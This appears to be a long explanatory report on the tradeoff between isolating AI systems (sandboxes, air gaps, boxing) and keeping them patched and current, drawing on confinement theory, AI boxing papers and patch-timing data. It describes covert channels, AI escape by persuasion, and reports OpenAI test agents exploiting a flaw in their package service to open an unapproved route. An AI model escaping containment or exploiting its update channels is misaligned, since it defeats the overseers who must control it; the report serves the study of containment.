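# The tradeoff between isolating powerful AI systems and keeping them current

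## What isolation means, and what it takes to keep an AI system current

Isolating an AI system means removing or restricting the connections between the computers it runs on and everything else. Organisations do this to keep attackers out, to stop thieves from copying the model, and increasingly to stop the system itself from acting where nobody intended. An AI system also has to stay current, because its software needs repairs, developers release better models, and the facts it relies on change. Nearly everything needed for this comes from outside, so a system with no route for updates becomes outdated. But any route that lets an update in may also be used by an attacker, an impatient employee or the AI.

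The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, faced this conflict when it designed closed computing environments for research on sensitive data. Under its *Turing security configuration*, researchers working at Tier 2 and Tier 3 cannot browse the internet or copy and paste text across the environment's boundary. If one of them finds halfway through a project that the analysis needs another software package, someone has to open a route to bring it in.

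Data Safe Haven's *Safe Haven Management design*, the engineering documentation for these environments, describes two such routes. The quicker one is a package proxy, an internal server that fetches packages from the internet so that the closed machines don't have to. Because it fetches on demand, it keeps a live, though narrow, internet connection. The other is a mirror, a stored copy of the public collection, held on a pair of servers. The outer server accepts no incoming connections. It downloads packages and pushes them to the inner server, which can make no outgoing connections, so an attacker who took over the inner server could not send data out from it. The mirror is slower because a first full copy of PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, can take two weeks, and a newly approved package reaches the researcher only after the next synchronisation.

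At Tier 3, a person must also approve the package. Under Data Safe Haven's *Software approval policy*, the researcher files a request explaining what the package would make possible and what risks it might bring. A member of the project team accepts or rejects the request. If it is accepted, the administrators of each running environment decide whether to adopt the longer list of approved packages. Reviewers have to watch for impostor packages with names close to the intended ones, and keep in mind that anyone can upload arbitrary data to PyPI without review.

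The proxy and the mirror are both update channels, which are permitted routes for software, data, fixes or new models to enter an isolated system. Few systems can go without one for long. The institute's firewall lets even the closed machines reach a short list of internet addresses for software updates and virus definitions.

### From sandbox to air gap

The word "isolated" covers a wide range of arrangements. A sandbox, at the loose end of that range, is a restricted software environment for running a program or an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by running commands and using tools), usually on a machine connected to others. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, sorts sandboxes along three axes: which tools the model may use, how well the sandbox protects the machine that hosts it, and what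 the model can reach over the network. A sandbox can be strict on one axis and lax on another. For example, a well-sealed virtual machine with an open internet connection protects its host but little else.

An air gap is a strict form of isolation in which a system has no network connection to less trusted networks. Shirey's *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (2007) sets two conditions: the systems have no physical connection, and data moves between them only by hand, under human control, as when a person carries a disk across a room. Commercial usage is looser. IBM's guide *What is an air gap?* (Flinders and Smalley) includes "logical" air gaps, which Shirey's definition excludes because they are software partitions between systems that remain interconnected.

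| Arrangement | What can still cross | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with internet access | Anything the network carries | Damage to the host machine |
| Sandbox with a package proxy | Live requests for packages, and the packages | Ordinary browsing and uploads, for as long as the proxy holds |
| Closed network with a one-way mirror | Copies pushed inward on a schedule | Connections from the inside to the internet |
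| Air gap | Whatever a person carries in or out | All network traffic, in both directions |

Press reports and company statements rarely make clear which row applies. For example, OpenAI called one of its test environments "highly isolated" although the machines there could install packages through an internal proxy.

Writing on AI safety uses two more terms, boxing and containment. Boxing means keeping an AI system in an environment that limits what it can affect and whom it can communicate with. Containment is the aim of boxing, and it means that the AI has no effect outside its environment except by permitted routes. Sandboxes and air gaps are ways of boxing, and both leave the permitted routes open. For example, an AI behind an air gap still affects the world whenever someone reads its answer and acts on it.

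### Attackers out, secrets in, actions in

A boundary can keep attackers out, keep secrets or model weights in, or confine an AI's own actions. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run it. People often merge these purposes, though a measure that serves one well can be useless for another. An early safety policy from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used "containment measures" to cover defences against both a malicious actor stealing a model and a model escaping by itself during internal use.

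Blocking all incoming connections to a server keeps outsiders from connecting to it, but a program already running on the server can still open outgoing connections and send any data over them.

A cap on outgoing traffic helps protect a large model's weights because they take up so much space that copying them over a slow enough connection would take a long time and be easy to notice. Anthropic described such limits in May 2025 and expected them eventually to make it very difficult to remove weights undetected, even for an attacker who had otherwise broken deep into its systems. But any practical cap would still let through a command that deletes a database or a research secret that fits on a few pages. To protect such secrets from state attackers, the research organisation RAND considers heavier measures in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, including isolated facilities, intensive vetting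 and restrictions on remote work and travel.

AISI's toolkit, for example, isolates an AI's actions. It runs the model outside the sandbox and sends only the model's commands into it, so a destructive command does its damage inside the sandbox. The weights stay outside, so the sandbox doesn't protect them from theft.

The most ambitious public design for protecting model weights shows how much the purpose of isolation matters. In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND proposed five security levels for AI developers in *Securing AI Model Weights*. They judged it infeasible at the time to protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers, SecurityWeek reported. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted requirements for the fifth level. Their draft puts the whole development network behind an air gap and the weights in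 inner enclaves, with hardware that limits outgoing data. It treats a misaligned model, one whose goals depart from what its developers intended, as a form of insider threat. They expect defences against spies and against such a model to overlap substantially, but version 0.1 contains no measures specific to misaligned AI. OpenAI has since worked on that side of the problem. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, it described moving the training and evaluation of its most advanced models into offline environments. The move followed a series of incidents, according to Campbell (2026) in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

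The purpose of isolation also determines which updates are dangerous. If the purpose is to keep attackers out, the danger is in incoming data, such as a corrupted package that does harm once inside. If it is to prevent theft of the weights, outgoing data matters more. If it is to limit the AI's own actions, update requests are a risk too, because each one sends a message outside and the AI can probe a channel that answers its requests. A one-way gateway, which is hardware that passes data in only one direction, can block outgoing data but doesn't stop a corrupted package from coming in.

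### What ages, and what must cross to renew it

Keeping an AI system current can mean updating at least four things: its surrounding software, the model itself, the model's safeguards and monitoring, and its knowledge of the world. These go out of date for different reasons.

The surrounding software, which includes the operating system, the code libraries and the programs that deliver the model's answers, ages as people find faults in it. A patch is a change to software that repairs a fault, often a security flaw. Connected machines can fetch patches automatically. On an air-gapped machine, Flinders and Smalley note, administrators must download and install each update by hand, and the machine quickly falls out of date if they do not. Copying in every update as soon as it appears is not workable either. The University of Edinburgh's *Upstream package repository mirroring* explains that the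 university keeps its own copies of public software collections for about a thousand machines because it cannot apply all updates automatically, and the public collections typically delete an old version as soon as a security update replaces it. A site without its own copies may therefore find that the version it depends on is no longer available.

The model does not change once its training ends, so it falls behind as developers release better ones. To update it, someone must bring in a complete new set of weights, which is a very large file, or train the model further inside the boundary. Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, reported that American government agencies do both. They bring NVIDIA's open models into air-gapped systems, train them there on their own data and keep the resulting weights. Open models suit this because their makers publish the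 weights, so a customer can carry in a copy. The maker of a closed model would have to place its weights, which are its most valuable secret, inside somebody else's boundary and trust that boundary to protect them.

Safeguards become less effective as attackers learn to get around them. They include classifiers, which are programs that check a model's inputs and outputs, along with monitoring and the staff who respond to misuse. In its May 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic wrote that their overall effectiveness may shift as attackers and defenders adapt to each other, and it planned for this with threat intelligence, rapid response, and rewards for people who report weaknesses. To keep safeguards current, operators have to bring in new filters and send reports of attempted misuse to the people who build them. On a secret network, someone must clear those reports for release first.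 However, isolation also gives attackers less chance to practise, because an isolated system has fewer users and its operators know who they are. This helps less if the same model is on public sale, because attackers can practise on the public version.

A model's built-in knowledge stops with its training data. New documents are small and easy to move, so knowledge is the easiest part of the system to update. It is perhaps also the hardest to update safely, because a document can contain text written to mislead the model that reads it. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all external data in a physically separate staging area until it passes automated screening, with people reviewing anything flagged. They concede that even the best available detection won't stop sophisticated adversaries. Briefly opening internet access instead also carries risks. King's College London, which runs closed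 environments for research data, warns that temporary access can let malicious software in and sensitive data out.

The layers also depend on one another. A new model may need newer software to run and newly tuned safeguards before anyone should rely on it, so a delay in one channel can hold up an update that has already arrived through another.

### Stale updates, slower fixes and workaround channels

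The most visible drawback of isolation is staleness, the gap between the software and information in an isolated system and what is available outside. Much of it is harmless. For example, last year's statistics package computes the same averages as this year's. Staleness is more serious when an analyst asks a model about a conflict that began after its training data ended, particularly if the model produces an answer anyway.

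Isolation also delays fixes. Once someone discovers a fault, the maker has to write a patch, and then people at the isolated site have to learn of it, carry it across the boundary, check it and install it. Isolation lengthens every step after the first, and it can lengthen the first as well, since the maker's engineers cannot log in to look at what went wrong. But it also makes the fault harder for an attacker to reach in the meantime, so measurement is needed to tell whether a slow patch behind a boundary is worse than a quick one without it.

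The third cost is workaround channels, which are unapproved routes that people or an AI create because isolation denies them something they need. These routes can undo the isolation itself. In *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud*, Arenas, Atkins and colleagues (2019) planned for "workaround breach", in which well-intentioned researchers using the environments described above find the rules cumbersome and copy a dataset to a personal device. They argued that an institution that systematically treats data as more sensitive than it is puts the data at greater risk, because it gives honest people a reason to go round the rules. This was an assumption behind their design, and they gave no figures for how often it happens. An AI can also open a route of its own, as OpenAI's test agents did in July 2026 by exploiting a flaw in the service that supplied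 their software packages.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theoretical arguments can show that something must be true if their assumptions hold, but not how often it happens. Measurements of patching provide rates, but mostly for ordinary business networks, so applying them to a closed network running AI requires further argument. A documented breach proves that a route existed, but not how often such routes succeed, because most failed attacks and most undetected successful ones never become public. Official inquiries go deeper than news reports because they have access to witnesses and secret records, though each examines one failure in hindsight. Standards and design documents record their writers' intentions, and companies choose what to disclose about their own incidents.

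Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, propose that a claim about a system in real use can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it depends on. If no agent escapes a sandbox during a week of testing, that supports a claim about those agents, in that sandbox, with the tools they had that week. It does not support the same claim about next year's model, or about the same sandbox after an administrator opens a new update channel.

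## Theoretical arguments: a useful system cannot be fully closed

Computer scientists were trying to isolate untrusted programs decades before powerful AI existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) described a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The customer can stop the program from reading other files, but it might still pass the customer's data to the program's owner. Such a leak generally leaves no sign, whereas wrong answers at least give the customer evidence for a complaint. Lampson called preventing these leaks the confinement problem.

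### Why Lampson gave up total isolation

A solution has to work for any program, including a hostile one. The program may stop working under confinement, but it must not be able to leak data. Lampson's first requirement was that a confined program be memoryless, meaning that it keeps nothing between one use and the next. Otherwise it could collect a customer's data and hand it over the next time its owner ran it. For a memoryless program, one more rule is enough. Under this rule, which Lampson called total isolation, the program cannot call any other program, so the data can only go back to the customer.

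Lampson judged this rule "quite impractical". Almost any program needs the supervisor, which we would now call the operating system. A program calls the supervisor to open a file, and the supervisor also acts without being called when the program reads input or takes its turn on the processor. These interactions can leave traces that another program can observe. For example, a program can signal to anyone watching the machine's performance by making the machine busier or idler. Lampson called routes like this covert channels because nobody intended them to carry information. Even the bill for running the program could carry a message, since the program's owner has to receive a copy. Restricting the form of the bill would cut the message to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it would take far more drastic measures.

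Lampson therefore proposed looser rules. A confined program may call other programs if the customer trusts them or if they are confined too. The customer decides what information goes into the bill and every other visible effect, and the supervisor enforces those decisions, if necessary by slowing the program down. Because enforcement may take a lot of resources, Lampson offered the less demanding alternative of accepting some leakage and limiting its rate. The caps on outgoing traffic that Anthropic described in 2025 apply the same idea to model weights. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, so the customer relies on a supervisor whose designers may have missed a channel.

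A fixed model that starts every conversation afresh can satisfy the ban on memory, but an agent that keeps notes or learns from its own work cannot. Lampson's rules also let the customer receive every answer the program gives. This is harmless when the only worry is a leak to the program's owner, but it matters more when the program is an AI whose answers might themselves do harm.

### Secrets must not flow out, untrusted data must not flow in

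In the same year, Bell and LaPadula (1973) gave a general mathematical model of computer security in *Secure Computer Systems*. The rule now named after them gives a security level to every subject (a program acting for a user) and every object (a file or other store of information). As *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) restates it, a subject may read an object only if the object's level is no higher than the subject's, and may write to it only if the object's level is no lower. A program working at the secret level may therefore read public files but not write to them, so even a hostile program cannot move secret information to a lower level.

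The Bell-LaPadula rule lets information move upward whether or not it is trustworthy. In the 1977 MITRE report, Kenneth Biba addressed this with a second scale, the integrity level *il*, which reflects how much damage sabotage of the information could do. Under his strict integrity rule, a subject *s* may read an object *o* only if *il(s)* ≤ *il(o)*, and may write to it only if *il(o)* ≤ *il(s)*. This means a program must not read data less trusted than itself or alter data more trusted than itself. Biba counted running a program as reading it, because the machine gets its instructions by reading them, so his rule also covers software updates.

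Suppose an isolated network ranks high on both secrecy and integrity, and the public internet ranks low on both. Installing a patch from the internet satisfies Bell-LaPadula, since a secret system may read public material, but it breaks Biba's rule, since a trusted system would be running untrusted code. Outgoing messages satisfy Biba's rule but break Bell-LaPadula.

| Crossing | Bell-LaPadula rule | Biba's strict rule |
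|---|---|---|
| The isolated system reads or runs a public update | Allowed | Forbidden |
| The isolated system sends an answer or a request to a public machine | Forbidden | Allowed |

With both rules in force, nothing can cross in either direction. This is stricter than an air gap, which still allows a person to carry in a disk.

In practice, people change the labels, as when a reviewer tests a patch and declares it trustworthy or an official clears a secret answer for release. Biba's model relies on integrity levels assigned outside it, and he acknowledged that its protection is only as good as those assignments. A reviewer who approves a software package for one of the Alan Turing Institute's closed environments is in effect raising the package's integrity level. The rule also does little to prevent accidents, so a faulty patch from an honest supplier can pass.

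Outgoing and incoming risks also require different protections. According to Purdue's *Access Control* lecture notes, a program cannot leak a secret it has never read, but it can introduce bad data without reading anything. An operator can therefore protect a secret by withholding it from the program, but keeping bad data out requires some trust in whoever supplies the data.

Biba also considered letting a program read any file, with the program's integrity level dropping to the file's if the file's was lower. He proved that if information can pass along a chain of programs and files, the last file's level can never exceed the first's. Under this rule, an AI model that had read the open web would count as no more trustworthy than the web, and it could no longer change anything ranked above its new level. Only a restart would restore its old level. Biba found the rule disagreeable in practice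 because programs would lose the ability to modify files they needed.

He recommended the strict rule as a significant barrier to Trojan horses, programs that hide a harmful function, but conceded that some organisations would find it too cumbersome. For them he offered a fallback that dropped the ban on reading less trusted data and relied on programming conventions and users' own checks to defend against hostile incoming code. Like Lampson, he started with a rule that gave strong protection and then had to loosen it so that people could do their work.

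### From confined programs to boxed AI

Writers on AI boxing consider this problem for a program that might be cleverer than the people confining it. In a 2009 talk, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed that researchers should first create advanced AI inside simulated worlds and observe it there, an idea he developed in 2010. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), an account of the talk, lists his other conditions: no "red pills" (ways out of the simulation, after the film *The Matrix*), no external input, and slow progress.

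Chalmers concluded that a perfectly leakproof simulation was "impossible, or at least pointless". To be useful or even interesting, an AI must have some effect on people. They must at least observe it, and observing it lets information out. He proposed the ban on input because he worried that a superintelligence that had read human writing could model its observers' psychology and behave in whatever way would persuade them to release it. His argument assumes that the AI far exceeds human ability, that it wants to leave, and that its observers are able to let it out. He thought the method was more likely to work with early systems that had not reached that level of ability.

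Training today's language models on human text already violates his ban on input, and each update about current events violates it again.

In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defined an AI confinement problem and proposed a protocol that might delay the harm from a superintelligence while letting people benefit from it. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues credit him with the idea of making confinement more secure by letting the AI answer only yes or no. They also quote his view that nobody should let the AI out under any circumstances.

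A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so *n* answers can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities. An engineer could therefore use twenty answers to find the best of about a million designs, but the AI could use the same answers to steer the engineer towards a design it preferred for its own reasons. Yampolskiy's restriction thus depends on risk falling faster than usefulness as the output shrinks. That is plausible for some questions, particularly where people can check the answer themselves. He was no more hopeful in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), where he repeated an earlier assessment that researchers generally consider confinement impossible to maintain. That assessment reports expert opinion and does not prove the claim.

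Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined a less restrictive arrangement, an "Oracle AI" that acts on the world only by answering questions. Those answers may be most of what its users want. They saw no strong reason to think that AI would stop at human-level ability, and they allowed that its goals might be flawed. On those premises, they concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. The person reading the answers is one weak point. Alfonseca and colleagues cite an experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which a person played the AI and tried to talk another person into releasing it. Such an exercise shows that an AI might get out by persuasion, but not how often trained staff with rules and colleagues around them would give way.

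An oracle, an AI limited to answering questions, also needs input to be useful. Its users have to describe their problem, and if they ask about the present state of the world, someone has to supply current facts.

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) addresses the narrower problem of containing an artificial general intelligence (AGI) while developers test it before use. An AGI is an AI with at least human ability across most tasks. The paper assumes that careful teams will test such a system, that its motives will be uncertain, and that testing it may itself be dangerous. Alfonseca and colleagues credit the paper with setting out the tradeoffs between containment methods, and warn that the most secure method could make the AI useless. A test container also burdens developers, who may find ways round an air gap if it slows them too much. These workarounds are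 therefore part of the containment problem even if the AI never tries to escape.

### The argument, premise by premise

Taken together, these writings support an argument with four premises:

1. A system is valuable only if its output reaches someone or something outside.
2. It stays valuable only if new software, models or information reach it from outside.
3. Any route that carries these things can also carry something harmful.
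4. Pressure to open routes grows with the system's value.

If a system needs both input and output, it cannot be fully closed while it remains useful. If every route in or out also carries some risk, a useful system cannot be perfectly safe either. The premise about pressure implies that boundaries will tend to loosen as the systems behind them improve.

**Value requires output.** This is close to true by definition, but the output can be tiny. A tester may need only a pass or a fail. A mathematician could ask for a proof and have a separate program check every step before a person reads any of it, which leaves little room for persuasion. Even if the users work inside the boundary, as analysts on a classified network do, the output leaves with them when they write reports and advise people elsewhere. A useful system must produce some output, but that doesn't imply a need for free conversation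 or a network connection.

**Staying current requires input.** People mostly want powerful AI for work on changing subjects, such as assessing a current conflict or defending networks against new attacks, and a stale model gives worse answers there. A system that performs as well as it did on its first day can also lose much of its value because a rival has a better one. The objection from narrow uses is strong on this point, because an AI that transcribes a fixed archive may do the job equally well for years, and an unrepaired flaw may cause no harm in that time if attackers cannot reach it. How much harm late patches cause in general has to be measured.

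The argument is weaker for testing. A team can load everything it needs onto a set of machines, seal them for a week and then wipe them. Little goes out of date in a week, and the isolation has to last only that long. Babcock and colleagues' test container has this advantage because it doesn't have to house the AI permanently.

However, developers often want to know how an agent behaves with realistic tools, and an agent that writes software may need packages that nobody thought to load. The package proxy that OpenAI's agents exploited was there to supply such packages. A team could instead preload a full mirror of the public package collection, if it accepted the delay and the storage. So a short test can do without live updates if developers accept more preparation or less realism. This doesn't help much once people want to use the model every day.

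**Each route carries risk.** The update that an operator wants to bring in may itself be dangerous, which is the risk Biba's rule addresses. Engineers can control what a route carries with a one-way gateway, which prevents an incoming channel from sending anything out. Formally verified containment would prove mathematically that a boundary enforces its stated rules. Neither would show that the update is safe.

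Still, the premise shows only that the risk is above zero. Lampson's proposal to cap leakage makes sense only if some leakage is tolerable, and most organisations accept small risks every day. The size of the risk depends heavily on how capable the attacker or the AI is. Chalmers thought a superintelligence that wanted to escape would almost certainly succeed, but he assumed it could work out human psychology. The theoretical argument doesn't give a probability of escape for the weaker systems that people actually have to box.

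**Pressure to open a closed system grows with the system's value.** This is a claim about organisations, so theory can only make it plausible. Users quickly notice the benefits of opening a route, whereas a breach may come years later or never. A developer that keeps a strict box may also fall behind one that does not. An AI that can communicate and wants to get out may add to the pressure by describing what it could achieve with more access.

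But value also gives owners a reason to tighten the boundary. A company with more valuable weights has more to lose from theft, and one that has just suffered incidents may close routes it used to leave open, as OpenAI did when it moved its frontier training offline. It is therefore more defensible to say that greater value gives owners stronger reasons both to loosen the boundary and to tighten it than to predict simply that boundaries loosen. Even an official tightening may not hold if the staff who lose access find another way to do their work.

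### What the computability result proves

Alfonseca and colleagues appear to offer a stronger argument, a mathematical proof that containment is impossible. They model a superintelligent machine as a program *R* that takes the state of the world, *D*, as input and acts on the world according to the result. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure, *Harm(R, D)*, that always correctly determines whether a program will do harm.

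The proof that no such procedure exists uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alfonseca and colleagues construct a program called *HaltHarm*, which runs an arbitrary program *T* on an input *I* and then carries out a harmful action, so that it harms people exactly when *T* stops. If *Harm* worked for every program, applying it to *HaltHarm* would determine whether *T* stops. Turing's result rules this out, so *Harm* cannot exist.

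This rules out a perfect, general procedure for telling harmful programs from harmless ones. It doesn't show that a locked room or an air gap fails to keep people safe. Their definition of containment requires the strategy to let every harmless program act, so a barrier that blocks everything fails the definition even if it keeps everyone safe. The proof also assumes that the machine can already perform a harmful action, an ability a box is supposed to remove. It even relies on isolation at one step, where they reason that running *T* by itself harms nobody because a Turing machine (the abstract computer used in the proof) is isolated from the outside world.

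Alfonseca and colleagues discuss complete isolation, using the example of an AI inside a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks electromagnetic signals. They object that this would forgo the AI's enormous potential benefits. This is the same argument from usefulness, and the theorem does not strengthen it.

The result has other limits. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy points out that it holds only for arbitrary programs, so people may still be able to show that a particular program is harmless. A time limit also changes the problem, because anyone can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that many steps. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods remain possible, and that their error rate could at best be arbitrarily small, though never zero.

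The theorem applies more directly to the checks on an update channel. An update may be a program, so no scanner can correctly classify every possible update. Rice's theorem, which Alfonseca and colleagues also cite, extends this limit to any non-trivial property of what programs compute. A scanner can still avoid admitting anything harmful by refusing whatever it cannot prove safe. Formal verification can supply such proofs for restricted classes of programs, such as those used in train scheduling. But a scanner that always reaches a decision and never admits a harmful program must also refuse some harmless ones, because otherwise it would solve the halting problem. On an isolated network, one of those may be a patch that the system needs.

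## What late updates cost: models and measurements

A missing patch does harm only if someone exploits the flaw before the patch arrives, and a faulty patch can also do harm. Administrators of connected systems have weighed these risks against each other for decades. The same reasoning applies to an isolated system, though the sizes of the risks differ.

### Patching too early and too late

*Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) proposed a model for choosing when to install a patch. An administrator who installs a patch on the day of its release may get one that breaks the system. Waiting lowers that risk over time because other people find the patch's faults first, but it raises the risk of a breach because attackers have more time to build and share tools for exploiting the unpatched flaw.

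Their rule is to patch as soon as patching costs no more, on average, than leaving the flaw open. The cost of patching is the work of installing the patch, plus the probability that it fails times the cost of recovering from the failure. The cost of not patching is the probability of a breach times the cost of recovering from it.

"Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime" (2002) estimated how often patches fail by examining 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public catalogue that gives each known software flaw a number. Of these entries, 24 had no patch to judge. Vendors had revised or withdrawn 20 of the remaining 112 patches, about 18%. Co-author Adam Shostack later summarised the result on a mailing list as about one patch in six, with most replacements coming within about 30 days. The 18% figure probably overstates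 the harm, since a revised patch need not have damaged anything. The paper counted one Microsoft patch as bad for six months, although it was harmless for the first four and only then conflicted with a later release. The paper may also have missed revisions that the CVE entries did not link to.

Beattie and colleagues found that the curve of discovered failures bent at about 10 days and again at about 30, and recommended patching at one of those points. They acknowledged that, with so few cases, the bends could be due to chance. The median time before a vendor announced that a patch was faulty was 17.5 days, so a ten-day wait would have missed at least half of the faulty patches.

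They could not measure the probability of a breach, because it depends too much on the site. Researchers had deliberately exposed old, unpatched machines to the internet, and some were breached within a few days. They noted that a private server behind a firewall is less likely to be attacked than a public website with a controversial message. An air gap reduces exposure much further. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams later built a richer economic model for large organisations, which treats each new patch as a shock to both the secrecy and the availability of their systems.

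### What isolation does to the sum

Beattie and colleagues compared two costs. Adding them gives the expected cost of waiting *t* days after an update's release:

**C(t) = P_bad(t) × L_bad + P_breach(t) × L_breach**

- P_bad(t) is the probability that an update installed on day *t* turns out to be harmful.
- L_bad is the loss if it does.
- P_breach(t) is the probability that someone has exploited the unpatched flaw by day *t*.
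- L_breach is the loss from that breach.

The formula leaves out the work of installing the update, which the organisation must do sooner or later anyway.

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. A bad update causes a loss of 10 units, and the chance of getting one is 4% if the update is installed on day 0, 1% on day 10 and 0.5% on day 30. A breach causes a loss of 100 units. Each day of waiting carries a 0.1% chance of a breach on a connected system and a 0.005% chance on an isolated one.

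| Day of installation | Bad-update cost | Breach cost, connected | Total, connected | Breach cost, isolated | Total, isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 | **0.40** | 0 | **0.40** |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | **1.10** | 0.05 | **0.15** |
| 30 | 0.05 | 3.00 | **3.05** | 0.15 | **0.20** |

The connected system should install the update immediately, while the isolated system does better to wait about ten days. Waiting reduces the loss from bad updates by 0.3 units, so it is worthwhile as long as the daily chance of a breach stays below 0.03%. A slow update channel does the isolated system little harm, because installing on day 30 instead of day 10 adds only 0.05 units of loss.

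The 2002 rule from Beattie and colleagues is to patch when the two cost curves cross, which isn't necessarily when their total is lowest. If the probability of a bad update falls evenly over the first ten days, the curves for the connected system cross at about day three, so the rule would have an administrator patch then. But the total is lowest on day 0 and is already rising by day three.

Isolation also changes the losses, which the example holds fixed. A bad update probably does more harm on an isolated system, because the correction has to come through the same slow channel, and this favours waiting. A breach may also do more harm, because organisations tend to isolate the things they most want to protect. If the loss from a breach of the isolated system were 2,000 units instead of 100, it would offset the twentyfold lower probability, and the isolated system should patch as quickly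 as the connected one.

The formula also treats each update separately. An isolated site with a backlog has many unpatched flaws behind a single boundary. These may do no harm for years and then all matter at once, because an attacker who crosses the boundary can choose among them.

### When the AI inside can find the flaw

The isolated system's advantage comes entirely from its breach probability, which is low only if the attacker is outside. An AI agent running on the system is already inside. If it can find flaws in the surrounding software and has some reason to use them, an air gap does not reduce the risk of an attack from within.

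Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the agent itself has a 0.1% daily chance of exploiting the flaw, with the same loss of 100 units. The isolated system's daily probability of exploitation rises from 0.005% to 0.105%. Its expected loss becomes 0.4 if it updates on day 0, 1.15 on day 10 and 3.2 on day 30, so it no longer benefits from waiting. These figures are slightly worse than those of the connected system in the table.

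This applies only to flaws the agent can reach, such as those in its sandbox or in the server that supplies its packages, and only if the agent is able and disposed to exploit them. Some agents have already shown the ability. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software by itself, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents exploited a flaw in their own package service.

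Giving an isolated AI current information can also create risk. Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI compare old and new versions of a program, and so work out what a patch fixes, than to discover new flaws. An isolated AI could do the same if its operators gave it recent security bulletins, or the patch itself, before installing the patch. An isolated site that updates its AI's knowledge daily but its software quarterly therefore creates a risk that it would not have if both were equally out of date.

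Fast patching helps only with flaws that somebody has already reported and repaired. A zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, has no patch to install. Operators could ask the AI to search for such flaws and help repair them from inside, but they would be relying on it to report everything it found.

### How quickly attackers exploit published flaws

Measurements of the time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, identified 495 newly exploited ones in the first half of 2026. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports a median of 80 days from publication to known exploitation, down from 120 in 2025. That set includes old flaws that attackers took up late.

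The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity in the third quarter of 2026. Exploitation began an average of three days after disclosure, and 71% of it began within a week, according to *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). Attackers could use 34 of the 43 flaws without logging in or tricking a user into doing anything. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 exploited flaws from late 2024 to mid-2026, based on attacks against real servers running the company's software. Attackers had tried 36% of these flaws within a day of publication and another 27% by the end of the first week.

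Attacks can begin sooner than most organisations could install an update, even with a direct connection. In November 2026 VulnCheck set up decoy servers running OpenEMR, a medical records program with newly published flaws. Baines (2026) reported in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that the first attacks came within 24 hours of the flaws receiving their CVE numbers.

Attackers exploit some flaws before a patch is available. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports an estimate by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, that the mean time to exploit in 2025 was minus seven days, meaning that exploitation came on average a week before the patch. VulnCheck put the share of flaws exploited on or before the day of publication at 23.43% in the first half of 2026, down from 28.93% in 2025. Isolation has its clearest advantage against these flaws. A connected organisation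 that installs every patch within an hour is still too late, but an outsider may be unable to reach the same flaw behind an air gap.

All of these figures describe flaws that attackers exploited, but most flaws are never exploited. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by 13 November 2026 VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published that year, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 by another count. The exploited share stayed at about 1.4%. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI. So far, flaws found this way do not seem unusually dangerous. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 that Garrity examined, or 1.3%.

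The 1.4% figure should be read with caution. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which in itself increases the number of records. Garrity adds that attackers often start exploiting a flaw months or years after publication, so the share for 2026 may still rise. Even so, his count of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication has barely changed, at roughly 200 in the first half of 2026 compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. The number of patches has grown much faster than the number of urgent ones.

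An isolated site should be able to skip most patches if it can tell which are urgent. Staff who carry updates across by hand cannot bring in and check 100,000 repairs a year, but they don't need to, because most are for software the site doesn't run and attackers will ignore most of the remaining flaws. However, lists of exploited flaws record what attackers did on connected networks, so they are a poorer guide to what a spy determined enough to cross an air gap, or an AI already behind it, would exploit.

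### How long organisations take to patch

Connected organisations are often slow too. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days in Verizon's annual study of data breaches, up from 32 the year before. Across more than 13,000 organisations, only 26% of the flaws on the American government's list of known exploited flaws were fully patched, down from 38%. The incidents in the study took place between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so the data predate most of the surge in flaws found by AI.

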